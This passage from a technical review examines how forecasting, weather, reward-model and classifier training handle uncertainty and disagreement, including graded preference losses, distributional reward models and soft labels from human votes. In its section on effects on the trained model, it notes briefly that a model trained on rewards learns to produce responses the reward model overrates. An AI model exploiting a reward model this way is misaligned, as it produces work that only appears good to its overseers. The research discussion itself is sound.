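In *QuantSightBench*, the small change of leaving 90% out of the prompt did affect the results. GPT-5.4's intervals contained the answer 68.2% of the time instead of 75.3%, and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Claude Opus 4.6's intervals contained the answer 67.0% of the time instead of 73.6%, and its score worsened from 7.00 to 10.71. Qin and Andriushchenko describe the intervals without a stated level as less well calibrated. But a model given no level might reasonably produce intervals intended to contain the answer two times in three, and these would be well calibrated. Gneiting's advice to tell forecasters the penalty in advance applies here too, because the researchers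 scored every range as a 90% interval whether or not the prompt stated that level.

More reasoning mostly helped. With background information but no search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%. But in the experiments on AI judges, written explanations narrowed the distribution over scores. This may be because a judge's spread came from its token probabilities after it had settled on an argument, whereas these forecasters write the range themselves and can use the reasoning to decide how wide to make it.

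Neither benchmark tests models that give only a single number, so their results don't show whether asking for a range makes the central estimate better or worse. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasting methods using the same evidence. The method that builds a distribution from one piece of evidence at a time did better on most measures than the method that reads all the evidence at once. The second method also had to state its uncertainty so that the researchers could score it, so the improvement came from how the first method combined evidence, not from the format of its report.

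### Averages and ensembles in AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasting shows what a model learns when its training rewards a single best number. Suppose a storm will bring 40 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances. A model that predicts 40 mm for the first town and none for the second has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. Predicting 20 mm for both towns always gives an error of 800. Training on squared error therefore favors predicting 20 mm for both, even though neither town will get that amount.

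The alternative is an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one way the weather could develop. In a good ensemble, half of the forecasts would put the storm over one town and half over the other. Developers can train a model to produce such a set by using the CRPS as the training score.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has built models of both kinds. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, compare maps of their wind forecasts one and ten days ahead. By day ten, the forecast from the model trained on squared error had lost its fine detail, while individual forecasts from the model trained on a version of the CRPS showed no visible blurring. Lang and colleagues add that ensembles made by running several squared-error models usually have too little spread. The two models have similar designs but differ in more than the training score, so the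 comparison is not strictly controlled.

In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) trained one weather network first on the square root of the average squared error and then on the CRPS. The finished ensemble had a CRPS 8.3% lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 2022, averaged over forecasts one to ten days ahead. Its spread also closely matched its errors, with a ratio of 0.99, where 1 is ideal. Cheon tested individual design choices such as model size and the number of networks, but reports no test of the switch from squared error to the CRPS. Neither paper therefore gives a figure for how much that switch alone contributed.

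In July 2022, temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record. Five days ahead, the average of Cheon's 51 forecasts put England and northern France 7.7 °C above normal for the time of year, but the actual figure was 9.35 °C. The average left out the range of the individual forecasts, from 4.1 to 12.1 °C above normal, which would have shown a user that a hotter day was possible.

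## Training experiments with reward models

A reward model learns from people's opinions about pairs of responses, and another model then learns from the reward model's scores, so neither model can learn anything that the recorded opinions leave out. Raters often say how strongly they prefer a response, for example by choosing between "slightly better" and "significantly better". But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, developers usually keep only which response the rater preferred.

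### Adding the strength of a preference

Let $s$ be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one. The usual Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$ for every comparison. Three variants also use the strength of the preference:

$$\text{margin:}\ -\log\sigma(s-m), \qquad \text{scaled:}\ -m\log\sigma(s),$$
$$\text{soft label:}\ -p\log\sigma(s)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-s).$$

The margin comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models. The researchers set $m$ to 3, 2, 1 or 0 for preferences from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and also tried values a third as large. If the preferred response already scores 2 points higher, the plain loss is only 0.13, but with a margin of 3 it is 1.31, so training continues to widen the gap.

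The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs where one response was clearly better, and the larger margin helped more. But the model was already most accurate on those pairs without a margin, picking the preferred response in 79.1% of the pairs with the strongest preferences and 54.5% of those with the weakest. The margin also pushed scores toward two extremes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished after scaling.

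The scaled loss counts a strong preference as if it had occurred several times. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tests it on a dataset of human ratings. A model trained with the scaled loss reached 92.7% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for the plain loss. A model trained to predict how helpful people would rate a single response did about as well, at 93.0%. Training that model further with the scaled loss raised its accuracy to 93.7%, probably because ratings and comparisons contain partly different information.

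*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits the soft-label version of the loss to Gunter and colleagues. This version might treat "significantly better" as a 95% chance of winning and "slightly better" as 75%. It is lowest when the gap between the two responses' reward scores is 2.9 for a 95% label or 1.1 for a 75% label, while the other losses keep falling as the gap grows. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so under those other losses the label itself doesn't stop a model from becoming ever more certain that a "slightly better" response is better.

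The choice of loss can also change which response gets the higher score when, for example, 60% of raters find response A slightly better than response B and 40% find B significantly better.

| Loss | Weights or labels for "slightly" and "significantly" | Best gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 0.41 |
| Margin | 1 and 3 | 0.40 |
| Scaled | 1 and 3 | −0.69 |
| Soft label | 75% and 95% | −0.12 |

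With the plain and margin losses, A wins because more people prefer it. With the scaled loss, each person in the 40% who prefer B counts three times, so B wins by 1.2 to 0.6. A developer who picks one of these losses for its benchmark accuracy also decides, unintentionally, whether a minority with strong feelings should outweigh a nearly indifferent majority, which is a question of values.

### Clamping an overconfident judge

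When an AI judge replaces human raters, its probabilities can serve as soft labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of responses according to written principles. They trained a reward model on the language model's probabilities, which worked better than hard labels.

When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, however, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40% and 60%, and the assistant they trained behaved better as a result. Without the clamping, it learned to give more extreme responses.

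If nearly all the probabilities were extreme, nearly all the clamped labels must have been exactly 40% or 60%. Such labels contain little more information than hard labels. The benefit probably came from the lower confidence, just as assigning every winner a fixed 75% corrected most of the distortion in Kargi and Salinas's leaderboards.

### Why graded labels can contain less noise

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain how graded labels could help even when a developer only wants to know how often people prefer each response. They assume the labels are right on average, so if 80% of the population prefers A, the average label over all raters must be 0.8, whatever scale the raters use.

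With only wins and losses, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0, which gives an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If raters can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, the same average can come from 60% wins and 40% ties, with a variance of 0.06. If the scale includes a label worth 0.8, every rater can choose it, and the variance is then zero.

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so with unlimited data all three scales lead to the same reward model. With limited data, the less noisy labels make it harder for the model to learn chance patterns in the sample. Liu and colleagues formalize this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. They prove that, under their assumption, graded labels never have a higher complexity than binary ones. This gives a better guarantee about performance on new data, but it doesn't establish how much the actual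 error will fall.

The assumption is doubtful when a difference is small but obvious. Nearly everyone would prefer a text without a spelling mistake but call it only "slightly better". If "slightly better" means 0.75, the average label is 0.75, while the true share of people who prefer that text is close to 1. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. That would make the labels fit the theory, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions as well as give their own.

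To test the theory, Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to supply the "true" probabilities for existing pairs of responses, then drew labels at random according to those probabilities. They trained two small reward models five times on each kind of label. The table gives their average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
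| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties as a label. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the kind of label changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The researchers generated the labels to be right on average, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's labels are right on average.

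A second experiment kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Without ties, the models' log scores against the large model's probabilities were 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69, so both were badly overconfident. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, the scores improved to 0.33 and 0.60. Accuracy on RewardBench reflected little of this benefit, hardly changing for Llama (76.6% to 76.7%) and rising from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma.

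### Learning what "slightly better" means

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses all require a developer to choose numbers for each level of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues let the training choose them instead. Their reward model still gives each response a single score, but the training also fits thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ for how large a gap each level requires. If $s$ is now the score of A minus the score of B, the chance that a rater places A at least $k$ levels above B is

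$$P(\text{level} \ge k) = \sigma(s - \zeta_k).$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A scores 2 points higher than B. The rater then has an 82% chance of calling A at least "slightly better", a 62% chance of calling it at least "better", and a 27% chance of calling it "significantly better". The chance of exactly "better" is the difference between the last two, about 35%. If the rater gives that answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.35$, or about 1.04. In the most successful version, the thresholds for preferring B are the same with the sign reversed.

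The experiments used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people compared responses on a seven-level scale. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
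| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

Learned thresholds had the best average, 78.5% against 76.8% for the scaled loss, but they beat all three alternatives in only half of the rows. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they beat all three in four of six cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, and chance could easily account for differences of this size.

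Another experiment in the paper suggests how much the results can vary. Afsharrad and colleagues moved different shares of the labels one level up or down at random and retrained the Llama model. Accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved, slightly above the 84.3% with correct labels. More errors shouldn't improve accuracy, so the difference of nearly four points is probably due to chance.

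They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb such errors. But half of the labels moved up and half moved down, so there was no consistent shift for the thresholds to absorb. A simpler explanation is that these errors rarely change which response wins. "Slightly better" turns into "better" or "about equal", but never into "slightly worse". The direction of the preference therefore seems to matter far more than its exact strength for picking the better of two responses.

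The exact strength of a preference matters more if a developer wants the model to predict it. On 448 test comparisons, the model with learned thresholds predicted the right level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to the other reward models after training, those models predicted the right level only 11% to 16% of the time. Random guessing among seven levels would be right 14% of the time, so these low scores may just reflect badly fitted thresholds.

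### Are smaller error margins better?

The largest improvement that Afsharrad and colleagues report is over the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Their plain Llama model ranked the worse response higher in 433 RewardBench pairs, and the one with learned thresholds did so in 282. In those pairs, the plain model scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the other model. The researchers conclude that the second model makes milder errors, which would matter for any model trained on its scores.

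The drop in the number of errors is easy to interpret, but the drop in their size may partly reflect a change in the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by eight would leave each ranking unchanged and make each error margin eight times smaller. The largest error margins were about 20 and 2.5, a ratio of 8, and the averages have a ratio of 7.6, which is close to what a change of scale alone would produce.

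The two training methods also set the scale of the scores differently. With learned thresholds, the scores and thresholds could grow together without limit, so the researchers added a penalty on large thresholds, which keeps the scores small too. The plain loss has no such penalty, and the gaps between scores tend to grow during training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.83 means 98% confidence in the wrong response, so the plain model is overconfident on these pairs. But a developer could correct much of this overconfidence by dividing all the model's scores by one number fitted to held-out comparisons.

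The scale also need not affect the model that learns from the scores. Developers usually penalize that model for moving too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Dividing both the scores and $\beta$ by eight changes nothing. A fairer test would compare the size of each model's score gaps on pairs it ranks wrongly with the size of its gaps on pairs it ranks correctly, or rescale both models on held-out data and compare their log scores.

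### When the data hide who is asking

So far, each response has had a single score, even when the raters disagreed about it. Their disagreement may depend on what researchers call hidden context, which is information the dataset doesn't record, such as whether a rater is an expert or a beginner. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that Bradley-Terry training on such data implicitly ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule scores a response by how often it beats the alternatives, averaged over all raters.

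Suppose 60% of users rank a short answer A first, a detailed answer B second and a very long answer C third, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each alternative in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, for an average of 70%. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, B gets the highest score, although most users prefer A to B. If the developer leaves out C, A gets the highest score. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses are in the data. Like other methods that use only wins, the Borda count also ignores how much each group cares.

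Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives a bell curve for each response, described by its mean and variance. A developer can use the variance to spot responses on which users may disagree. But a bell curve has only one peak. If half of all users would rate a joke 1 and the other half 5, the best-fitting curve peaks at 3, a rating nobody would give.

### Giving each response a distribution of scores

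*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that can represent both groups. It gives a probability for each score from 1 to 9, which it reads from the language model's probabilities for those digits. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a random score for A is higher than one for B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j).$$

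Training raises the probability that the preferred response's random score is higher than the other response's. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which scores are continuous and the difference between the two random scores follows a logistic distribution centered on the difference between two fixed scores.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 130,000 comparisons. When they used the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the benchmark. Using the most probable score instead of the mean reduced accuracy far more, by 8.7% to 17.5%, largely because it produced ties, as in the earlier experiments with AI judges. So a developer who reduces the distribution to its mode loses most of its value.

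A distribution learned from comparisons isn't necessarily an accurate measure of uncertainty. If the model puts all its probability on a score of 5 for both responses, the formula gives each a 0% chance of winning, which makes the loss infinite. If the model gives both responses the same distribution, the loss is lowest when that distribution is flat. Training therefore widens the distributions even when the two responses are plainly equal in quality. Different distributions can also fit the same comparisons. A 60% chance that A beats B could mean that A always deserves a 5 and B varies, or that B always deserves a 5 and A varies.

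The researchers reduce this freedom by labeling responses as good, normal or bad and training the model to put its probability on scores of 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. On RewardBench, the calibration error for these three categories was 10.6% without the extra labels and 5.2% with them. The improvement is unsurprising, since the second model had been trained on the kind of labels used in the test.

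A test on role-playing conversations compared the benefit of the extra labels (good, normal and bad) with that of learning a whole distribution. The plain loss scored 63.5% on average. Learning the distribution alone raised this to 64.3%, and a scaled loss, which used the labels to weight each comparison by the difference in quality, raised it almost as much, to 64.2%. Combining the two gave 65.4%.

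### Distributions of any shape

Wang and colleagues propose a model that uses diffusion, a method better known from image generators. It starts from random numbers and removes noise in ten steps, guided by a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. The result is one possible reward. Repeating the process 32 times gives a sample from a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

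Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion model with ArmoRM, a single-number reward model trained on the same data and built on the same language model. The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across six benchmarks, and ArmoRM averaged 62.3. Skywork-Reward-V2, another single-number model of similar size, averaged 76.9 after training on other data, so the quality and amount of data can easily outweigh the format of the reward. *RewardUQ* similarly found that, among models that add uncertainty bounds to their scores, model size and the model from which training started affected accuracy and calibration more than the method of estimating uncertainty did.

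Evidence that the peaks correspond to groups of people is weaker. Wang and colleagues show one example in which 100 samples from the diffusion model form several separate clusters, while ArmoRM necessarily gives the same number 100 times. The example doesn't show whether human raters would split into the same clusters.

The test on HelpSteer2, where several people rated each response from 0 to 4, is more informative. Raters differed by at least two points on the helpfulness of 43% of the responses. The diffusion model produced separate clusters for 63% of the responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point. Separate clusters therefore hint at disagreement, but many appear where raters mostly agreed.

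For helpfulness, the diffusion model's distributions were also closer to the human ones than a fixed distribution that gives every response the same forecast. For correctness, the diffusion model was closer on one measure of distance and the fixed distribution was closer on two. The fixed distribution is a weak baseline because it ignores the response.

The distribution can help a developer decide when to distrust the model. After Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of comparisons in which the two distributions overlapped most, accuracy on one test of helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. But developers can also filter a single-number model's comparisons by the gap between its scores, and testing the two methods against each other would show how much the distribution adds. When no comparisons were dropped, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised accuracy by less than 0.4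 percentage points. A similar adjustment that Wang, Zhang and Choi tried with AI judges helped about as little.

### Training a judge to predict the split

The distributions above describe the quality of a single response. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train AI judges to estimate the share of a population that would prefer response B to response A, which is simpler to check. The judge writes this share as a number in its answer.

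The experiments compared two kinds of training, each using 50,000 labels in total. Supervised training used 5,000 pairs of responses with ten labels each, and the judge learned to write the share of labels that favored response B. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one label each. Its reward was a proper scoring rule, so the judge's expected reward was highest when it stated the true share, even though it saw only one label per pair.

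The table compares the trained judges with two ways of reading the untrained judges' token probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant fitted to held-out comparisons. The squared error compares the judge's number with the corresponding share of ten labels, and agreement means the judge favored the majority's choice.

| Judge and method | Squared error | Calibration error | Agreement |
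|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.210 | 73.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6% |
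| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier reward | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement for both judges, and a log reward did less well. But for Gemma, temperature scaling gave the lowest calibration error and most of the reduction in squared error. A developer who needs only rough probabilities could start with temperature scaling, since it requires fitting only one number and no retraining. Training also made the judges less sensitive to response order. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs after training, up from 65%.

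Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of single labels to variety, because the judge trained on them saw ten times as many pairs. This is plausible, but the training method changed too. Supervised training treats the number as text, so if the right answer is 0.7, the loss doesn't treat 0.6 as a smaller error than 0.1, whereas the Brier reward does. Separating the two explanations would require also training with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs.

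The labels in this experiment came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people, so the judges learned how one language model simulates human disagreement. The researchers also tested their judges on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each labeled. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the expert majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This suggests that the training carries over to human preferences, but agreement with the majority doesn't measure whether the judge predicts how people divide.

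### Effects on the model that learns from the reward

Most of these studies measure whether a reward model or judge picks the better of two existing responses. Training is a harder test, because the model being trained will learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds that no benchmark contains. A small gain in accuracy could therefore improve the trained model a lot or not at all.

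Choosing the best of many responses puts a milder form of the same pressure on a reward model. Wang and colleagues had reward models select from up to 32 responses to questions on science, mathematics, code and following instructions. The diffusion model's average score across five tests rose from 51.2% with two candidates to 57.6% with 32. Some of the other reward models stopped improving or got worse as the number of candidates grew, as one would expect if they overrated some bad responses.

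Wang and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter assistant with three different reward models.

| Assistant | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewards | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Trained with ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| Trained with FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained with the diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

This is direct evidence that an assistant can improve when its reward model learns a distribution, but the advantage is small. Training with each of the three reward models raised MT-Bench scores by at least 12 points, and the diffusion model led to a score 1.2 points higher than FsfairX, a single-number model. The Arena-Hard scores are so low that they hardly separate the assistants. Wang and colleagues don't report how results varied across repeated training runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. Standard training of this kind uses a single number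 per response, which for the diffusion model is the mean of its samples. Any benefit therefore came from how the reward model learned, since the rest of the distribution wasn't used to train the assistant.

There is less evidence on preference strength. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that margins that adjust to the reward model's confidence improve results on downstream tasks, without extra work by human raters. In Whitfill and Slocum's experiment, the benefit of using preference strength appeared mainly on the differences that raters considered important, so an ordinary win rate would show almost none of it.

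## Training experiments with classifiers, and what deployed classifiers report

Classifiers allow a simpler test of soft labels than reward models do. A classifier already gives a probability for every class, and researchers can ask many people to label the same image or text. They can then train one network on the majority label and an identical network on the share of votes each label received.

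### One image, two training targets

Suppose 70 of 100 people say that a blurry photograph shows a cat, and 30 say that it shows a dog. Developers usually train a classifier to minimize cross-entropy, the log score for soft labels described earlier. For any number of classes it is

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln q_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ and $p_c$ is the weight that the label puts on that class. A hard label puts a weight of 1 on "cat". The vote shares put 0.7 on "cat" and 0.3 on "dog".

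| Classifier's probability for "cat" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain of that label, while with the vote shares it is lowest at 70% certainty. A classifier that is 99% certain then has a higher loss than one that gives every label equal probability.

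A developer can also draw one of the 100 votes at random on each pass through the data, so that the classifier is trained on "cat" in about 70% of passes and "dog" in the rest. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which compares ways of presenting votes to a classifier, points out that this has the same expected loss as training on the shares. Hard labels can therefore preserve the disagreement, which is lost when the developer uses the majority's answer every time.

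### Half a million votes on small pictures

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 human judgments, about 51 per image, of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight kinds of image network on the share of votes each class received for each image, using 9,000 images at a time, and trained the same networks on CIFAR-10's official labels for comparison.

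| Test images | Accuracy, official labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Log score, official labels | Log score, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

ImageNet-Far contains unfamiliar members of the ten classes, such as zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer". Accuracy rose slightly for every network on every test set. The log scores (lower is better) improved more, because the networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

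Some of the gain could come from the 51 voters correcting mistakes in the official labels, rather than from the soft labels themselves. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects by training on the original labels, then the new majority labels, then the vote shares. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose original labels were already reliable, nearly all of the gain came from switching from majority labels to vote shares. The gain was larger on a more ambiguous dataset. But in one comparison, testing the same classifiers against the new labels raised their accuracy by about 3%, which is more than Peterson and colleagues gained from soft labels in either row of the table.

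In a second experiment, they took eight networks already trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained them further in several ways. These are the log scores for one of the networks, DenseNet.

| Further training on | Against human votes | Against official labels | Against official labels, newer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Official labels with mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
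| Average vote shares of each class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Vote shares of each image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One random vote per pass | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, uses no human votes, yet it achieved most of the improvement for DenseNet. This suggests that much of the problem was overconfidence. For another network, PyramidNet, mixup achieved almost none of the improvement (0.51 to 0.49, compared with 0.28 for the vote shares). The researchers didn't test temperature scaling, the one-number correction that helped AI judges so much in the previous section, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit requires human votes.

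Accuracy under attack gives only limited support to the claim about robustness in the paper's title. An attacker can change an image's pixels very slightly so that a classifier misreads it. After a simple one-step attack, average accuracy was 20.8% for the networks trained on official labels and 24.5% for those trained on votes. Five of the eight networks did better when trained on votes, and two did worse. After a stronger attack that repeats the step many times, the averages were 0% and 1%. The attacks raised the log scores far less in the networks trained on votes, which still misclassified most images but with less confidence.

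### What else the money could buy

Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 people \$1.50 each, or about 39 cents per image. With the same number of votes, they could have labeled 51 times as many images once each, which would probably have improved ordinary accuracy more. Training on 9,000 images with 51 votes each gave 84.5% accuracy, whereas networks trained on 50,000 images with one label each were already so accurate that the researchers compared their log scores instead. A compromise is to collect extra votes only for images that people disagree about, since about 30% of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty.

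A few votes per item make a poor soft label. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, three people labeled each text, so the share who found it sarcastic can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. All three agreed on 83.9% of the texts. Some of that agreement must be chance. If 70% of all possible raters would call a text sarcastic, three random raters will still be unanimous 37% of the time.

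The fairest comparison would give each method the same budget. The experiment by Li and colleagues in the previous section came close, but it also changed the training method. Jiang and colleagues, whose raters estimated how likely a sentence was to be true instead of choosing a category, tested whether adding these estimates to the usual hard labels for a set of sentence pairs improved training. A smaller language model's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.8%, and its calibration error fell from 4.3 to 3.5 percentage points. For a larger model, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 92.9%, and the error fell from 2.5 to 1.7 points. The hard-labeled data already contained all of these sentences, so the gain must come from the richer labels, unless it is due to chance. But the estimates cost extra to collect, and the experiment doesn't show how much spending the same money on more hard labels would have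 helped.

Asking a language model for the votes would be cheaper still. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which studies how to use a model's probabilities in statistical analysis, reports that earlier work found language models only partly match the way people divide, and that the match varies by model.

### Predicting how people will disagree

Whether a blurry photograph shows a cat has a right answer, but whether a remark is ironic may not. Since 2021, researchers have run a competition called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) for systems that predict how people divide on questions like the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams took part. Systems predict the share of raters who chose each label in one task and each individual rater's answer in the other.

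The table shows how far predicted shares were from the real ones for the best system and for a baseline that gives every item the most common distribution in the training data.

| Question | Items | Labels | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply sarcastic? | 7,036 | 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Is the reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | Yes or no | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 500 | −5 to 5 | 0.98 | 3.23 |
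| Does one sentence follow from another? | 500 | Three, with several allowed | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The rows for the two rating scales use the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps the predicted probability would have to move to match the votes. The other two rows use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. On a yes/no question, this distance is twice the error in the share of "yes", so the best system's predictions for irony were off by 21 percentage points on average and the baseline's by 26.

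Part of this error is unavoidable because only about five people rated each reply. If 30% of all possible raters would call a reply ironic, the share among five of them would differ from 30% by 17 points on average, so even a perfect forecast of the population share would look poor.

The three highest-ranked teams predicted each rater's answers, then added up the predictions. The winners, Sorensen and Choi, showed a language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. These examples helped a lot, while the rater's age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that used ten examples per rater. Smaller networks trained on the task did at least as well on the two sets of 500 items. For irony, only the winners predicted individual answers significantly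 better than a baseline that always gives the most common label. Their error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the baseline.

The test also included no new raters. A system that has learned the habits of individual raters may be of little use to a platform that receives complaints from other people.

LeWiDi compares whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of soft labels. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which two simple training methods beat more complex ones. One trains on vote shares, and the other treats each rater's answer as a separate example. It makes sense that both did well, because their losses differ only by a constant factor when every text has the same number of votes.

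### How a majority label rewards the wrong classifier

Many tests of classifiers still treat the majority's answer as the truth. In the cat example, a classifier that matches the votes exactly, at 70%, then gets a log score of 0.36, while one that is 99% sure gets 0.01 (lower is better). Accuracy counts both as correct. Suppose instead that 30% of raters recognize a comment as an insult because they belong to the group it targets. A classifier that predicts their objection will get a worse log score on such comments than one that gives their view almost no probability.

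DenseNet's results show the same conflict on a small scale. Training the model on each image's vote shares improved its log score against human votes from 0.59 to 0.32 but worsened its score against the official labels from 0.14 to 0.17.

*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found a similar split when classifiers learned which emotions a text expresses. Hard labels did best on macro F1, which measures yes/no predictions by combining misses and false alarms. They scored 0.616, against 0.607 for the better kind of soft label, which counted strong emotions more heavily than weak ones. Soft labels did best on cross-entropy against the raters' vote shares. But when the researchers left out one annotator, weighting by emotion strength made the cross-entropy slightly worse (0.578, against 0.564 without it), so the benefit of weighting depends on who did the labeling.

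The usual remedy is to compare the classifier's whole distribution with the votes. LeWiDi used cross-entropy for this until 2025, when its organizers switched to the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances. They switched because Rizzi and colleagues had found that cross-entropy behaves in counterintuitive ways. For example, it penalizes even a perfect forecast when raters disagree, whereas the two distances are always 0 for a perfect match.

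With few raters, however, the new measures, like absolute error, can give a better score to a forecast that differs from the true share than to the true share itself. If 10% of the population would call a reply ironic and five people rate it, the forecast with the lowest expected Manhattan distance is 0%, which again leaves out the minority. One of the two teams that tied for first place in predicting the shares for irony had trained its system on absolute error to suit the measure. Squared differences would avoid both problems, as would the ranked probability score for rating scales.

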